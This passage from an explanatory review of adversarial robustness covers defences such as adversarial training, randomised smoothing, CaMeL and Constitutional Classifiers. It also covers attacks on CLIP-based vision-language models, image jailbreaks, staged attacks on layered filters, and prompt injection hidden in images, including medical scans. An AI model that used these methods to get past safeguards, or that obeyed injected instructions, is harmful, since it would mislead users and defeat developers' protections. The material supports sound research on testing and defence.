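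The evidence on compression favours superposition, but it comes mostly from the artificial task. A narrow layer also reduces normal accuracy. The CIFAR-10 transformer was right 58.7% of the time with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten, so the two-dimensional version is hardly a typical compressed network. Stevinson and colleagues report that another type of network showed the same increase in overlap while keeping more of its accuracy.

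To study transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the shifted-label set made with one network. Attacks on that original network most often fooled the types that learned most from the set. Five types is a small sample, but Engstrom and colleagues found that Nakkiran's examples, which do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing, fit the same trend. Transfer therefore seems to correlate with useful features.

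Stevinson and colleagues showed that attacks may not transfer between networks just because the networks learned the same task. In their artificial task, when the features in the training data were independent, each network arranged them differently, so attacks transferred only 5% of the time. When features appeared in linked pairs, the arrangements became more alike and transfer rose to 33%. When the data linked all the features in a fixed cycle, the arrangements were nearly identical and transfer reached 98%. All these networks were accurate, so a failure to learn the task can't explain the differences in transfer.

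Real photographs contain strong links between features, and the image networks arranged their classes in similar ways across training runs. Both accounts therefore predict that attacks will often transfer between ordinary image classifiers, so successful transfer doesn't favour either account. Both also give reason to expect transfer between vision-language models that reuse the same image encoder, because those models share the encoder's features and their arrangement.

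## Which defences have held up, and what do they cost?

Three kinds of defence for image classifiers have kept much of their claimed robustness under years of attack: adversarial training, certification by mathematical proof, and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The list comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), originally titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. For language models, system-level defences have the best record, and some held up when Ma and colleagues tested them with AutoDojo. Developers also add classifiers that block harmful requests and answers.

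Some of these defences remove failures, and others only make them harder to find. A proof that covers an image, or a hard limit on an agent's action, rules out the failure however many times an attacker tries, as long as the assumptions hold. A classifier leaves the failures in place but makes them harder to find. Adversarial training probably removes many failures, but without a proof nobody can say which images are safe.

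### Adversarial training since 2017

Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network under their strongest PGD attack. RobustBench now lists a network trained with their method at 44.04%, so years of better attacks have lowered the estimate by less than two points. Later versions of adversarial training have reached much higher accuracy under attack. The table gives some of the leading CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255.

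| Year | Main additions to the training | Normal accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training alone | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

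MeanSparse, a model that suppresses small variations in an adversarially trained network's internal activity, scores higher under AutoAttack (75.28%) than the top-ranked model. It ranks second because an attack using BPDA reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% normal accuracy.

On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, *VanillaBench* gives the top RobustBench score as 62.12%, with 78.80% normal accuracy. That score belongs to another MeanSparse model and comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may be a few points too high. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported 71.0% for a billion-parameter network trained on about a billion web images.

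The CIFAR-10 table understates the loss of normal accuracy. The first and last rows differ by only about one point, but the undefended network there is an old one. The best undefended models get 99.5%, so the most robust model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures as they do. *VanillaBench* compares robust models with undefended ones of exactly the same design. The average loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The undefended ImageNet scores come from an older training recipe, so the true loss there is probably higher.

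### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a model can overfit to specific types of attack. A model trained at 4/255 has been trained only on images in which no value moved by more than 4 levels. The usual $\ell_1$ test for ImageNet limits the sum of all the changes to 75, so an attacker can change 75 of the 150,528 values from black to white. With the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 2, the attacker can do this to four values, or make smaller changes to more of them.

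Some protection carries over to kinds of attack not used in training. Wang and colleagues trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but their largest model beat earlier models of that kind by 14.2 points under $\ell_2$ attacks and 12.9 points under $\ell_1$ attacks. Training on several kinds of attack at once also helps, but it involves a trade-off. Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved in 2019 that, for one simple kind of data, gaining robustness to one type of change has to reduce robustness to another. None of these budgets covers an attacker who can change the background freely, and such changes reduced the accuracy of Gilmer and colleagues' robust digit classifier to 0%.

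Robust models also make confident mistakes on images that aren't slightly altered versions of existing ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust ImageNet classifiers would label differently, each with high confidence. They made 1,008 such pictures using different pairs from a set of four classifiers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. A person's choice matched the majority of the other participants about 86% of the time and each classifier's label about half the time.

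That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two classifiers always disagree. Exactly one of them matches any given answer, so their average agreement with people has to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still chosen to be difficult for robust models, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. Even so, a model can score highly at 4/255 and still classify images quite differently from people.

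### The price in data and size

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one. In their main example, an input has $d$ values, each of which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other (or the reverse), plus a lot of random noise. The simplest way to learn the pattern is to flip the signs of the examples from one class, average all the examples, and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

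Take 10,000 values, noise with a standard deviation of 6, and an attacker who can change every value by up to 0.5. The accuracies follow from the normal distribution:

| Training examples | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | About 0% |
| 4 | Nearly 100% | 9% |
| 9 | Nearly 100% | 78% |
| 16 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

A weight learned from one example is mostly noise. This hardly affects normal inputs, because the errors in 10,000 weights largely cancel, but an attacker can choose an input that makes them all add up, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Averaging 16 examples cuts this noise to a quarter.

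Schmidt and colleagues showed that, whatever the learning method, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, when the noise is about as large as it can be while still allowing learning from one example. But for another artificial distribution, closer to black-and-white digits, they found that a simple non-linear step removed most of the need for extra examples.

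Robustness may also need larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy training labels closely must have, somewhere, a slope of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A steep slope means that a small change to the input can change the output a lot. A network needs about $n$ parameters to fit the labels of $n$ training images, but about $nd$ to also keep the slope low, where $d$ is the number of values in each image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. A network a hundredth of that size would have a slope at least ten times steeper.

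The theorem is consistent with the success of large networks in the table above, but it is a weak explanation for it. It sets a minimum slope but doesn't guarantee that a large network will be smooth. It also applies only to networks that fit their training labels more closely than the noise in those labels warrants, which a network trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images probably doesn't do.

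### Scaling up

Adversarial training is slow because every training step includes an attack. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. They reduced the computation by doing most of the training on images shrunk to a quarter of the pixels, with a one-step attack, and then training briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack. Shrinking the images cut the computation for a medium-sized network by about 75%, and robust accuracy fell from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final stage on full-sized images, robust accuracy was 39.3%.

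Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computing power could take this. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For perfectly realistic synthetic images, it is

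$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and less realistic images increase it.

The formula implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger run produced the current record of 73.71%.

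The forecast is much less encouraging, with robust accuracy levelling off near 90%. Reaching the level that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they put at 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The record run took a little over $10^{21}$, so the forecast extrapolates to nearly a billion times more compute. It also covers only one family of networks and one training method. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but it is hard to avoid the conclusion that current methods can't reach the human level by scale alone.

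### Are the remaining failures real?

To test whether people could beat the predicted ceiling of 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the altered images and then the originals. They got roughly 64% of the altered images right, and all three did at least 21% worse on them than on the originals. Assuming that people would get the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

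Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, most people made the same mistake as the network. Fort had made a similar objection about "Ensemble everything everywhere" based on only two images, so this is much better evidence that some successful attacks change what the picture shows.

Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so they account for only a small part of its failures. The estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. That estimate is rough because it rests on three people, all of whom worked on the study. The attacks were also designed against a network, as in the earlier experiments on people, so 90.46% may be too high. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, which makes them unusually easy to make ambiguous.

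### Certificates

A certificate is a proof, rather than evidence from failed attacks, that no permitted change to an image can alter the network's answer. One way to produce a certificate is to pass a range of values for each pixel through the network instead of a single value. If each pixel may change by up to 8 brightness levels, a pixel of brightness 120 becomes the range 112 to 128, and each layer turns the ranges it receives into ranges for the next. The answer is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class.

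The ranges tend to widen at every layer, so the network has to be trained to keep them narrow. RobustBench includes a small CIFAR-10 network trained this way. Its robust accuracy is proven to be at least 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true figure is known to within half a point. The trade-off is low accuracy on ordinary pictures, at only 44.73%.

Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. It has four steps:

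1. Train a classifier on images with random noise added, so that it can cope with noise.
2. Make many copies of the image to be classified, and add fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in each copy.
3. Classify all the copies and return the most common label.
4. Use the counts to estimate $p_A$, the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$, the probability of the runner-up.

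The vote can't change as long as the attacker's change to the image has a Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, so

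$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64.$$

The formula assumes the worst possible classifier. An attacker who moves the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. For a given $p_A$, the attacker gains most if the boundary between the winning label and the rest is flat and at right angles to the move. The centre of the cloud then starts 1.28 standard deviations inside the boundary. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, a move of 0.64 covers that distance, and the vote is tied at 50% each. For any other classifier with the same probabilities, the attacker needs a move at least as large to change the vote.

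This argument doesn't depend on gradients or on a particular attack, so an adaptive attack can't break it. Its main weakness is that nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so the defender has to estimate a cautious lower bound from a limited number of copies. The table shows the largest radius the defender can certify with 99.9% confidence when $\sigma$ is 0.5, even if every copy gets the same label.

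| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

Each noisy copy of an image requires a full run of the network. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the standard budget, moves it a distance of 1.74. Extending the guarantee that far would take about 27,000 runs per image, even if every run gave the same answer. Adding more noise would extend the radius with fewer runs, but it would also hide more of the image and lower accuracy.

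Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote gets right with a radius at least as large as the budget. On ImageNet, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% in 2019. Carlini, Tramèr and others raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it.

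The 71% is similar to the best result for adversarial training on ImageNet, but it applies to much smaller changes to the image. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a whole ImageNet picture, alters each value by about a third of a brightness level. The RobustBench test allows changes of 4 levels per value, or a length of about 6.1. For these larger changes, no one has yet proven an accuracy close to the measured results.

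### Limiting what a fooled model can do

A language model is hard to certify in this way, because nobody has a good measure of distance between texts. System-level defences avoid the problem by limiting what can happen if planted text fools the model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, works this way.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address that Anna gave in the meeting notes. CaMeL gives this request to a planning model, which never receives the notes. The planner writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts Anna's address, fetches the report and sends it. Ordinary software then runs the program, using a second model with no access to tools to extract the address from the notes.

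An instruction planted in the notes can't add a step, because the program was complete before the notes were opened. It could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Anna's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may receive it. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. If a rule forbids sending private files to an address taken from a document that outsiders can edit, the software blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

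This removes a class of failures, as a certificate does, provided that the software works and the rules are right. It covers only actions, so planted text can still make the agent give a false summary of the notes. Users may also approve requests without reading them, especially if the software asks often.

In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text. The drop in completed tasks was far larger when Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini. Writing a correct program in advance is harder than working through a task one step at a time, so CaMeL probably reduces a weaker model's performance more.

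Better models won't remove this drawback entirely. Ma and colleagues point out that system-level defences need a clear specification of what the agent is meant to do. A user who tells an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list hasn't supplied one, and a plan written before reading the list can't contain the right steps.

### Classifiers around a language model

CaMeL doesn't help against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the harm lies in the answer itself. The main defence against them is a set of classifiers around the model. Anthropic described one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, in unusual detail in early 2025. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that language models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

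In total, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype defence without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. A revised version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels within days, and at least one of them had a universal jailbreak.

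A later version, published in 2026, cut refusals of ordinary requests to about 0.05% and used much less computation. Most of the saving came from screening every conversation with a check that needs little computation and running a more demanding check only on those that looked suspicious. If the first check uses 1% as much computation as the second and flags 5% of conversations, the system uses on average 6% of the computation needed to run the second check every time. However, harmful conversations that the first check misses never reach the second. The reported figures all come from the developer and concern a narrow range of subjects, mainly weapons, so they may not apply to a filter that has to cover every kind of harm.

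Layered defences are weaker when an attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, because the attacker can then work on the layers one at a time. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts independently, getting through all three at once takes about 1,000 attempts on average, while getting past them one at a time takes about ten attempts each, or 30 in total. McKenzie and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind in 2025, and it succeeded 71% of the time against a set of layered filters that had stopped the ordinary attacks they tried. A developer can make such attacks harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the attempt.

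Making attacks harder can still be worthwhile. In the prompt-injection competition described earlier, MELON raised the average number of attempts per success from about 9 to 250. If a developer suspends an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker with a 0.4% chance per attempt has only about a 4% chance of succeeding first. This protection weakens when attackers can open new accounts or practise on a copy of the filter. Also, once someone finds a universal jailbreak, other people can use it with almost no effort until the developer updates the classifiers.

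## What does a shared encoder expose to attack?

Many vision-language models use image encoders from the same few public sources. An attacker can study one of these encoders in private and may then be able to fool every model that uses it. These attacks can often make a model misidentify what an image shows, but it has proved much harder to make a model break its developer's rules with an image designed using a different model.

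### CLIP and the models built on it

The best-known shared encoder is CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors, called embeddings, of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training them together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training pulls each image's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

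Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Let $s_{jk}$ be the similarity between image $j$ and caption $k$. For a batch of $b$ pairs, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for picking the right caption for image $j$ from the $b$ captions in the batch. The second is the same loss for picking the right image for caption $j$. The temperature $\tau$ is a number CLIP learns during training.

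Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the only other caption. Dividing by $\tau$ gives 30 and 20, so the right caption gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-10})$, or more than 99.99%. A matching pair therefore only has to be more similar than the mismatched pairs. Its similarity can stay far below 1, which leaves attackers a lot of room to make a mismatched pair score higher.

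CLIP can also sort images into classes it was never specifically trained on, which researchers call zero-shot classification. It computes embeddings for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a car", and gives the image the label whose embedding is nearest to the image's own.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes how open vision-language models are usually built. Developers take a language model trained on text and a ready-made image encoder such as CLIP. They then train a connector, often a small network, to turn the encoder's output into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words, so the language model never receives the pixels themselves. LLaVA, for example, joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna (*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*,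 2026).

Many models can share one public encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use the same version of CLIP, so anyone can download a working copy of part of either model. Several kinds of input can also share one representation space. ImageBind, an open set of encoders, puts images, text, sound and thermal images in one space, so a picture of a dog is placed near a recording of barking. A common space lets an attacker disguise one kind of input as another, such as a sound whose encoding is close to a picture's. CLIP is shared in both ways, since its space holds both images and text.

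### Moving an embedding

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked the common space directly. The attacker chooses any text $t$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that brings the image's embedding as close as possible to the text's:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; 1-\cos\big(\theta_I(x+\delta),\,\theta_T(t)\big),$$

where $\theta_I$ and $\theta_T$ are the image and text encoders. PGD solves this in the same way as it attacks a classifier.

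The objective doesn't depend on any task. A system built on the encoder computes $\phi(\theta_I(x))$, where $\phi$ might be a classifier, a search engine or an image generator. If the altered image has nearly the same embedding as the words "a photo of a car", then $\phi$ will usually treat it as a car, whatever $\phi$ is. The attacker doesn't need to know which systems will use the image, and the attack can even work on systems built after it.

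Zhang and colleagues took 100 ImageNet pictures and gave each one a random target label. These are their results for classification with ImageBind:

| Budget | Average similarity to the target text | Images classified as the target |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.09 | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% |
| 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% |

Ordinary pictures had an average similarity of only 0.29 to their correct labels. Changing each pixel value by one brightness level was enough to make a picture match the wrong label about twice as well as ordinary pictures match the right one.

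The other tasks gave weaker but similar results, partly because the systems worked badly even without an attack. When an image generator used the embeddings of altered pictures (with a budget of 16/255), a separate classifier gave 64% of its images the attacker's label. With unaltered pictures, only 42% got the correct label. Zhang and colleagues also altered thermal pictures of street scenes to move their embeddings towards that of the text "A criminal with a gun". A language model that used these embeddings described something unsafe in about two-thirds of cases (the paper gives both 64% and 68%), and in none with the original pictures.

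The attack also worked on sound, even though ImageBind had never been trained on pairs of sound and text. When the attack was allowed to make large enough changes, ImageBind gave every altered recording the attacker's label. This result is less impressive because ImageBind labelled only 23% of unaltered recordings correctly.

Compressing each picture as a JPEG before encoding it cut the attack's success rate on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, but the rate rose to 88% when Zhang and colleagues put a smooth approximation of JPEG compression into the attack, much as BPDA does. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) reports that cleaning inputs with a generative model reduced attack success to near zero, but adaptive attacks have beaten similar defences of image classifiers, such as PixelDefend.

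### Using public encoders against other models

A company can keep its model secret, but an attacker can still build an attack on a public encoder and hope that it transfers. For a small change $\delta$, the rise in the target's loss is roughly

$$\delta\cdot\nabla L_{\text{target}}(x).$$

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses this approximation to explain why attacks that work perfectly on a substitute can fail on other models. Only the part of $\delta$ that lines up with the target's gradient contributes to the attack. Attacking several substitutes at once helps because it favours directions that work on all of them.

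Zhang and colleagues measured this using two public CLIP encoders, a vision transformer and a ResNet, which is a type of convolutional network. ImageBind is based on a vision transformer, and AudioCLIP, another shared embedding space, is based on a ResNet.

| Encoder used to build the attack | Success on ImageBind | Success on AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, vision transformer | 100% | 1% |
| CLIP, ResNet | 0% | 88% |
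| Both together | 100% | 90% |

These high figures are weak evidence about unrelated models, because ImageBind's image encoder started out as a CLIP encoder and the AudioCLIP results come from a partly trained version that was still close to CLIP. The attacks did not transfer to the fully trained AudioCLIP, so further training can change a model enough that attacks no longer transfer from the public encoder it came from.

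Amazon's Titan, a commercial embedding service whose design is secret, was harder to fool. Only 3% of the images built on public encoders fooled it directly. Zhang and colleagues then used those images as starting points for an attack that queries Titan repeatedly, which succeeded on 42% of 50 images after an average of about 18,000 queries each. Starting from the original pictures gave 30%, so the public encoders helped, but most of the success came from the queries. The queries cost about a dollar per image, so price would not stop a serious attacker, though a limit on queries might.

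*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a single perturbation transfers across images and encoders. The attacker adds the same fixed pattern to every image, with a budget of 12/255. Huang and colleagues built the pattern using 64 public CLIP encoders and tested it on nine others. They define the success rate as the relative fall in the model's score, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. Averaged over eight sets of images, the success rate was 75.6% for the pattern built with 64 encoders, 69.2% with 16 and 48.4% with one.

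At each step, the method uses only a few encoders, giving priority to those the pattern has not yet fooled. With 16 encoders, random selection gave 66.9% and the best selection rule gave 69.2%. Most of the improvement over one encoder therefore came from having more encoders, which anyone can download.

Huang and colleagues also tried the pattern on four open vision-language models. Scores on captioning images and answering questions about them fell by 4% to 67%, depending on the model and the test. LLaVA's scores fell by 25% to 40%. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that LLaVA's language model receives a separate vector for each patch of the image, while the attack was aimed at CLIP's single summary vector. These figures measure how much the models' answers got worse, which is easier to achieve than making a model give an answer the attacker chose. The main tests included no commercial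 chatbot.

The evidence on closed chatbots is mixed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), by Zhao and colleagues, set the pattern for this work, though Zhang and colleagues point out that JPEG compression defeats its attack. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported that M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An attack counted as successful if another model judged the chatbot's description of the altered image similar enough to a description of the target image. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) surveys M-Attack and its successors and still finds such attacks of limited use against advanced closed models. That paper proposes a new attack, which is a reason to stress the weaknesses of older ones, but success rates also depend heavily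 on how closely an answer has to match the target.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested a more practical goal, using altered images to get AI agents past limits on price. Attacks built on one open vision-language model succeeded against GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time. Using two models raised this to 41%, and adding two more only to 45%. The same paper compared how well the attack worked on different encoders:

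| Encoder | Success |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP, a close relative | 52% |
| SigLIP | 45% |
| InternViT | 39% |

The paper calls these figures preliminary. If they are roughly right, about half of the attack's effect depended on details of CLIP, and the rest came from something that separately trained encoders have in common. This split matters because fewer new models use CLIP. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists three recent open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL, each with its own encoder. Attackers still usually use CLIP as their substitute for the target model. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used three public CLIP encoders to attack 15 other models.

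### Image jailbreaks that work on only one model

An attacker who has a model's weights can use an image to get past its safety training. Carlini and colleagues found that the best text attacks available in early 2023 made Vicuna produce toxic text only 8% of the time when the attacker could change up to 30 tokens. They warned that the low rate was not evidence of safety, because the same attacks failed even on test cases where they had made sure that a successful input existed. With images, where gradients are a much better guide than for text, they easily got several open vision-language models to produce harmful text.

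Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, confirmed this on a much larger scale. For each of 30 models, they separately optimised an image to make the model give harmful answers to a whole set of requests. Every attack succeeded within 500 steps, even on models built on safety-trained language models. These results slightly overstate the weakness of carefully trained models, because turning a language model into a vision-language model can accidentally undo some of its safety training.

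The images then failed on every other model, even those that shared an image encoder or language model with the one attacked. Schaeffer and colleagues also built images that jailbroke eight models at once. Attacking several models together normally helps transfer, but these images failed on all models outside the eight. This seems to contradict the evidence that attacks transfer through a shared encoder.

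Schaeffer and colleagues tested near-copies of a model to find out how similar two models had to be for an attack on one to work on the other. They used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and useful the models' answers were.

| Target of the jailbreak | Result |
|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | Score of about 87.5% |
| Same starting weights, extra training data | Rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
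| Same model after three times as much training | About 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
| Same parts, but with the connector trained alone first | No transfer |

The last row suggests that the connector matters. Training the connector alone first gives it different weights at the start of joint training, and that was enough to stop the attack. Images made by attacking eight near-copies together worked almost perfectly on a ninth, unless the ninth had its connector trained alone first. A developer that releases many slightly different versions of a model may therefore help attackers attack a version it keeps private.

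Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A 20-token text attack chooses from about $10^{104}$ strings, while a 512 × 512-pixel image has nearly $10^{1,900,000}$ possible versions. With that much choice, an attack can easily find a solution that works only on the models it was built on, even when there are eight of them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers also have a great deal of freedom and often transfer.

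### How both findings can be true

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a better explanation. They compare two models that give exactly the same output for every input but store information differently inside. The first computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal vector. The second computes

$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x),$$

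where $Q$ is, for example, a rotation. If an attacker changes the input $x$, both models make the same mistake. If the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal vector, the first model's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. These are equal only if the two internal spaces line up in the right way.

In two dimensions, suppose $w$ points east and the attacker pushes the internal vector east. If the second model's space is rotated by a quarter turn, the same push has no effect on its output. With a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second model, as a share of the effect on the first, is about

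$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

For 4,096 dimensions, a common size in language models, that is about 1.2%, and it is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image affects the language model like a direct change to its internal vectors, because the encoder and connector place vectors straight into it. On this account, different connectors have the same effect as the rotation, even though every model receives the same pixels. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that changing how the connector was trained stopped image jailbreaks from transferring between otherwise identical models.

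Their experiments support the theory. They trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks on the pixels transferred between the copies, but attacks on an internal layer mostly did not. They also optimised jailbreak text against two vision-language models at a time and tried it on 14 others. Success on individual models ranged from 0% to 100%, so text jailbreaks can transfer very well, but not reliably. Image jailbreaks transferred between two models when their connectors' output vectors were closely aligned.

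Attacks on an embedding can get past this obstacle because their goal differs from a jailbreak's. Every connector learns to make its language model describe a picture of a dog as a dog. If an attacker moves another picture's embedding to where those of dog pictures normally lie, each connector will probably pass on the same false meaning. A jailbreak usually needs vectors that no ordinary picture produces, and nothing in training makes two connectors treat such vectors alike. This is an inference from separate experiments, since neither Zhang and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two goals on the same models.

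It also suggests that an embedding attack can, at best, make the model respond as it would to a real picture of the attacker's target. That is enough to hide a weapon from a filter or make an agent choose the wrong product, but not to make a model answer a dangerous question that it would have refused after seeing the real picture.

Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they have not ruled out transferable image jailbreaks, and that optimising the images differently might have changed the result.

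### Text that the model reads correctly

An attacker can also put text in the image. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP recognised the word correctly but gave it too much weight, because it had learned from captions on the internet, where words in a picture often name what it shows.

Text in an image can act as an instruction to a vision-language model, which makes this kind of attack a form of prompt injection. In 2025, Clusmann and colleagues tested prompt injection on medical images by instructing models to overlook a lesion. In some attacks, they put the instruction in the image itself, in writing that a person could easily miss. All four commercial models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were vulnerable.

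These attacks need no gradients, no substitute model and no budget. They should also transfer between models, since any model that can read will recover the same words. A better encoder may be more vulnerable, because it can read smaller or fainter text. Robust fine-tuning trains an encoder to give nearly the same embedding when pixels change slightly, but that doesn't address the problem, because the encoder's output is already accurate. The mistake is to treat words in the image as evidence of what it shows or as a command from the user.

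### Models without a separate encoder

Some newer models turn images and text into one sequence of tokens and train on both from the start, instead of using a ready-made image encoder. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Meta's Chameleon, at the time the only open family of models built this way. Chameleon still has a separately trained part that turns each image into 1,024 vectors and rounds each vector to the nearest entry in a fixed list. This rounding blocks the gradient, just as thermometer encoding did in image classifiers.

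The attackers worked around the rounding by using a small network as a smooth approximation of it. They tried two versions on 80 harmful requests, with no limit on how much the image could change.

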